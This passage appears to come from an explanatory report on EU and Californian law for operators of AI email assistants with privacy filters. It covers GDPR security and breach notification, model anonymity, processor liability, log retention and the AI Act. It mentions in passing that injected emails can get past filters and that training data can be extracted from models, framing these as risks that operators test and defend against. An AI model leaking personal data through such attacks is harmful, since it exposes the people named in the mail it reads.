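The GDPR does not set a maximum leak rate for filters. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the running example, this is Ruth's employer. Under Article 5, the controller must limit personal data to what its purpose requires, keep it no longer than necessary, secure it and be able to demonstrate all this. Article 25 requires the controller to build in such protection from the design stage, with default settings that use only the data each purpose needs. An assistant that opens ten years of mail to answer a question about last week is hard to reconcile with these requirements, however good its filter is.

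Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Where appropriate, this includes a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of the controller's measures. One test before launch is unlikely to be enough for a system whose model and tools change every few months.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had taken data from Bulgaria's tax authority and published it. The court held that a breach does not in itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. An operator whose filter fails can therefore defend itself with a record of sound tests. A high score on a fixed benchmark would probably be a weak defence, because the published state of the art now includes adaptive attacks.

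Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err and against attacks on confidentiality. An assistant that summarises mail is probably not high-risk, but one that an employer uses to decide whom to promote or dismiss probably is.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU has split its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, into separate legislation. The AI part, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

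### When a model counts as anonymous

A developer may argue that the GDPR does not apply to its model because the model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to judge this claim in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts their data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a query produces it, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

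An output filter screens only the model's replies. The Board notes that such measures may not affect someone with direct access to the model, and that an assessment of anonymity must consider direct access. A filter alone is therefore unlikely to make a freely downloadable model anonymous, since anyone can run the model without it. For a model that only a company's employees can access, the Board accepts that regulators may expect a different level of testing.

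Like Nasr and colleagues, the Board holds that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It lists attacks that a test might include, such as membership inference and extracting training text, and tells regulators to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests.

None of this exempts Ruth's employer, because Paul's emails are personal data when the assistant reads them, even if the model is anonymous. The Board has also published a report that is more useful for that situation, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), by the privacy specialist Isabel Barberá. It explains how an operator of a language model can map where data flows, estimate each risk, choose measures and reassess the remaining risk, and it applies the method to examples such as a customer-service chatbot. The Board commissioned the report as expert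 advice, and it does not necessarily represent the Board's position.

### Is a bypass a notifiable breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, so getting past a filter is not always a breach. No personal data is disclosed if an injected email passes the filter but the egress rules stop the data from leaving, or if a tester extracts only invented records. If Paul's address and diagnosis reach an attacker's server, that is a breach even if nobody has looked at them yet.

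Article 33 then requires the controller to notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The only exception is a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, and the controller must still record it. If the risk is high, as it could well be with health data, Article 34 normally requires the employer to tell Paul as well.

This rule is hard to apply to misuse. If Ruth has the assistant compile Paul's evening routine from public pages, security has not obviously failed, though the employer may still be breaking other parts of the GDPR. The rule is also hard to apply to reports from security researchers. A researcher who extracts data only from their own account has not exposed anyone else's. But the report shows that the same attack could have worked before, so the operator should search its records for signs of it.

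The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax the duty to report breaches. A controller would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and would have to do so only if the breach was "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). If an attacker obtained only Paul's work phone number, the employer might have to report it today but probably not under the new rule. The EU's data protection authorities support this change but oppose the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

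For now, the 72-hour rule stands. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. White reported that the member states also want companies to report incidents through national portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission had proposed. The EDPB adopted a draft common notification form in June, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

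### Who answers for an outside filter supplier?

A supplier that runs the filter on its own servers normally handles the data on the employer's behalf, which makes it a processor under the GDPR. The employer remains answerable to the regulator and to Paul. Under Article 28, the employer may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and the contract must cover security, confidentiality and help with the employer's own duties. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the employer without undue delay.

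A regulator can also fine the supplier for its own failures, and Paul can claim compensation from it if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the employer's instructions. If both companies share responsibility for the harm, Article 82 lets Paul recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can reclaim the other's share. A supplier that uses the employer's flagged messages for its own purposes, such as training a better filter to sell, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

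The developers of a free package such as guardrails-ai are not processors when an operator runs it on its own computers, because they do not process anyone's data. If a malicious version steals personal data, the operator has to show that it chose, checked and updated the software with appropriate care. A supplier's test results can help show this, but they come from the supplier's installation, and only the operator can test the filter with its own mailbox, tools and display.

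### May an operator keep flagged text?

The GDPR doesn't forbid keeping logs of flagged messages and sets no fixed period for keeping them. The operator needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, such as investigating attacks or correcting the filter's mistakes. The legal basis can be a legitimate interest in protecting a network, as long as the operator keeps no more than it strictly needs. Health information requires a further justification under Article 9. A log of flagged messages from a personnel department will contain a lot of health information, so the employer should establish that justification before it turns logging on.

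People named in the log keep their rights over the data about them. Paul can generally ask for a copy of his data, even though he has never used the assistant, and in some circumstances he can have it erased. An employer that can't search the log by name will struggle to meet these requests.

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. This duty will start when the other postponed duties do. The logs are records of the system's operation and need not include the full text of every message, so the employer could keep the time, the rule and the outcome for six months and delete most of the text after a few weeks.

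Testing a filter on records of invented employees makes it easier to prove that the filter works while keeping little personal data. The employer can store every message and reply from these tests for years, and show them to a regulator or an outside tester, because they contain no real person's data.

### The comparison with California

California's breach notification law is closer to the way PII detectors work, because it covers a list of items, chiefly a person's name combined with data such as a social security number, a driving licence number or medical information. The duty to notify arises when an unauthorised person acquires such data, or probably has. Since January 2026, the business must generally notify the people affected within 30 days. The law has no general exception for breaches that are unlikely to cause harm.

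Redaction also directly affects a business's liability in California, where consumers can sue if someone steals their "nonencrypted and nonredacted" information because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. They can claim damages without proving a loss. The amount was originally $100 to $750 per person for each incident and has since been adjusted for inflation. If a stolen mailbox contains data on 10,000 people, the original minimum comes to $1 million. Like Article 32, the California law sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable security". The state is also introducing independent cybersecurity audits for businesses whose use of data poses a significant risk, with the first reports due in April 2028.

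California's breach statute would not cover the sentence about the night shift's only forklift driver, because the sentence contains no name. In the EU it is personal data about Paul's health, and if the assistant revealed it to an outsider, Ruth's employer would have 72 hours to decide whether to report it.
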